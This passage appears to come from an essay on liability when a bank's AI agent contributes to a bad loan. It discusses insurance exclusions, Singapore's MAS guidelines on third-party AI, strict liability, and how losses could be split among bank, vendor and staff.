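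Insurance may not cover the difference. Since January 2026, standard American policy wording has let insurers exclude generative AI from commercial general liability cover, according to the same piece, which also reports that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. General liability policies mainly cover injuries and property damage, so they were unlikely to pay for a bad loan even before the change. A bank should look more closely at its professional liability and cyber policies, which might pay if a borrower sued over a wrongful refusal or a leaked file. The bank's provisions and capital normally have to absorb the loss on the loan itself.

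Under new guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), banks will be accountable for the AI in their services even if another company develops or operates it (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). MAS issued the final version on 7 October 2026, and it takes effect a year later (Xinhua, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026). The draft already called for due diligence, contractual protections and contingency plans (Bird & Bird, *Singapore*). In 2027, MAS will ask the industry what further guidance it needs on AI agents (Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, 2026).

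ASIFMA (2026), which represents financial firms in Asia, had asked MAS to concentrate on AI that a firm buys directly from a supplier. The request is understandable, because a bank may have no way of knowing whether the surveyor who values the pump maker's factory used a language model to write the report. But the bank can still check the valuation.

### Who should bear the loss

The argument for leaving the loss with the bank is that it chose the borrower, set the agent's limits, would have kept the interest if the loan had gone well, and holds capital to absorb such losses. American Banker's article says that courts are placing liability on the organisation that deploys the AI. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* proposes strict liability for such firms, which would make them liable without proof of fault, so that they can't use an agent's apparent autonomy to avoid responsibility.

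Strict liability would make little difference to the pump maker's default, since the bank has already lost the money. It would matter more to a company or guarantor harmed by an agent's mistake. But it could discourage banks from using an agent that makes fewer mistakes than their analysts, unless the same rule applied to the analysts' mistakes.

Others would put more of the loss on the vendor, which can correct a flaw once for all its customers and may be the only party that knows the model has changed. A vendor that risks only a year's fees has too little reason to prevent errors that cost banks far more. But the vendor doesn't choose the borrowers or decide how carefully the bank checks the drafts. Even unlimited liability might not cover the banks' losses, because few vendors could pay €500m if ten banks each lost €50m through the same flaw.

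Personal consequences give the people who review a loan a strong reason to read it properly. But no analyst can repay €2.4m, and officers who fear for their jobs may refuse loans to sound companies or hide their own mistakes. Britain's senior managers regime is a better model, because regulators judge managers on whether they took reasonable steps rather than on how things turned out.

The most sensible division is for the bank to bear the credit loss, the vendor to pay for failures that only it could have prevented, and individuals to answer for their conduct. An officer who checked the pump maker's accounts properly but misjudged the market should keep their job, while one who falsely claimed to have read the notes should face the same consequences whether or not the company repaid the loan.
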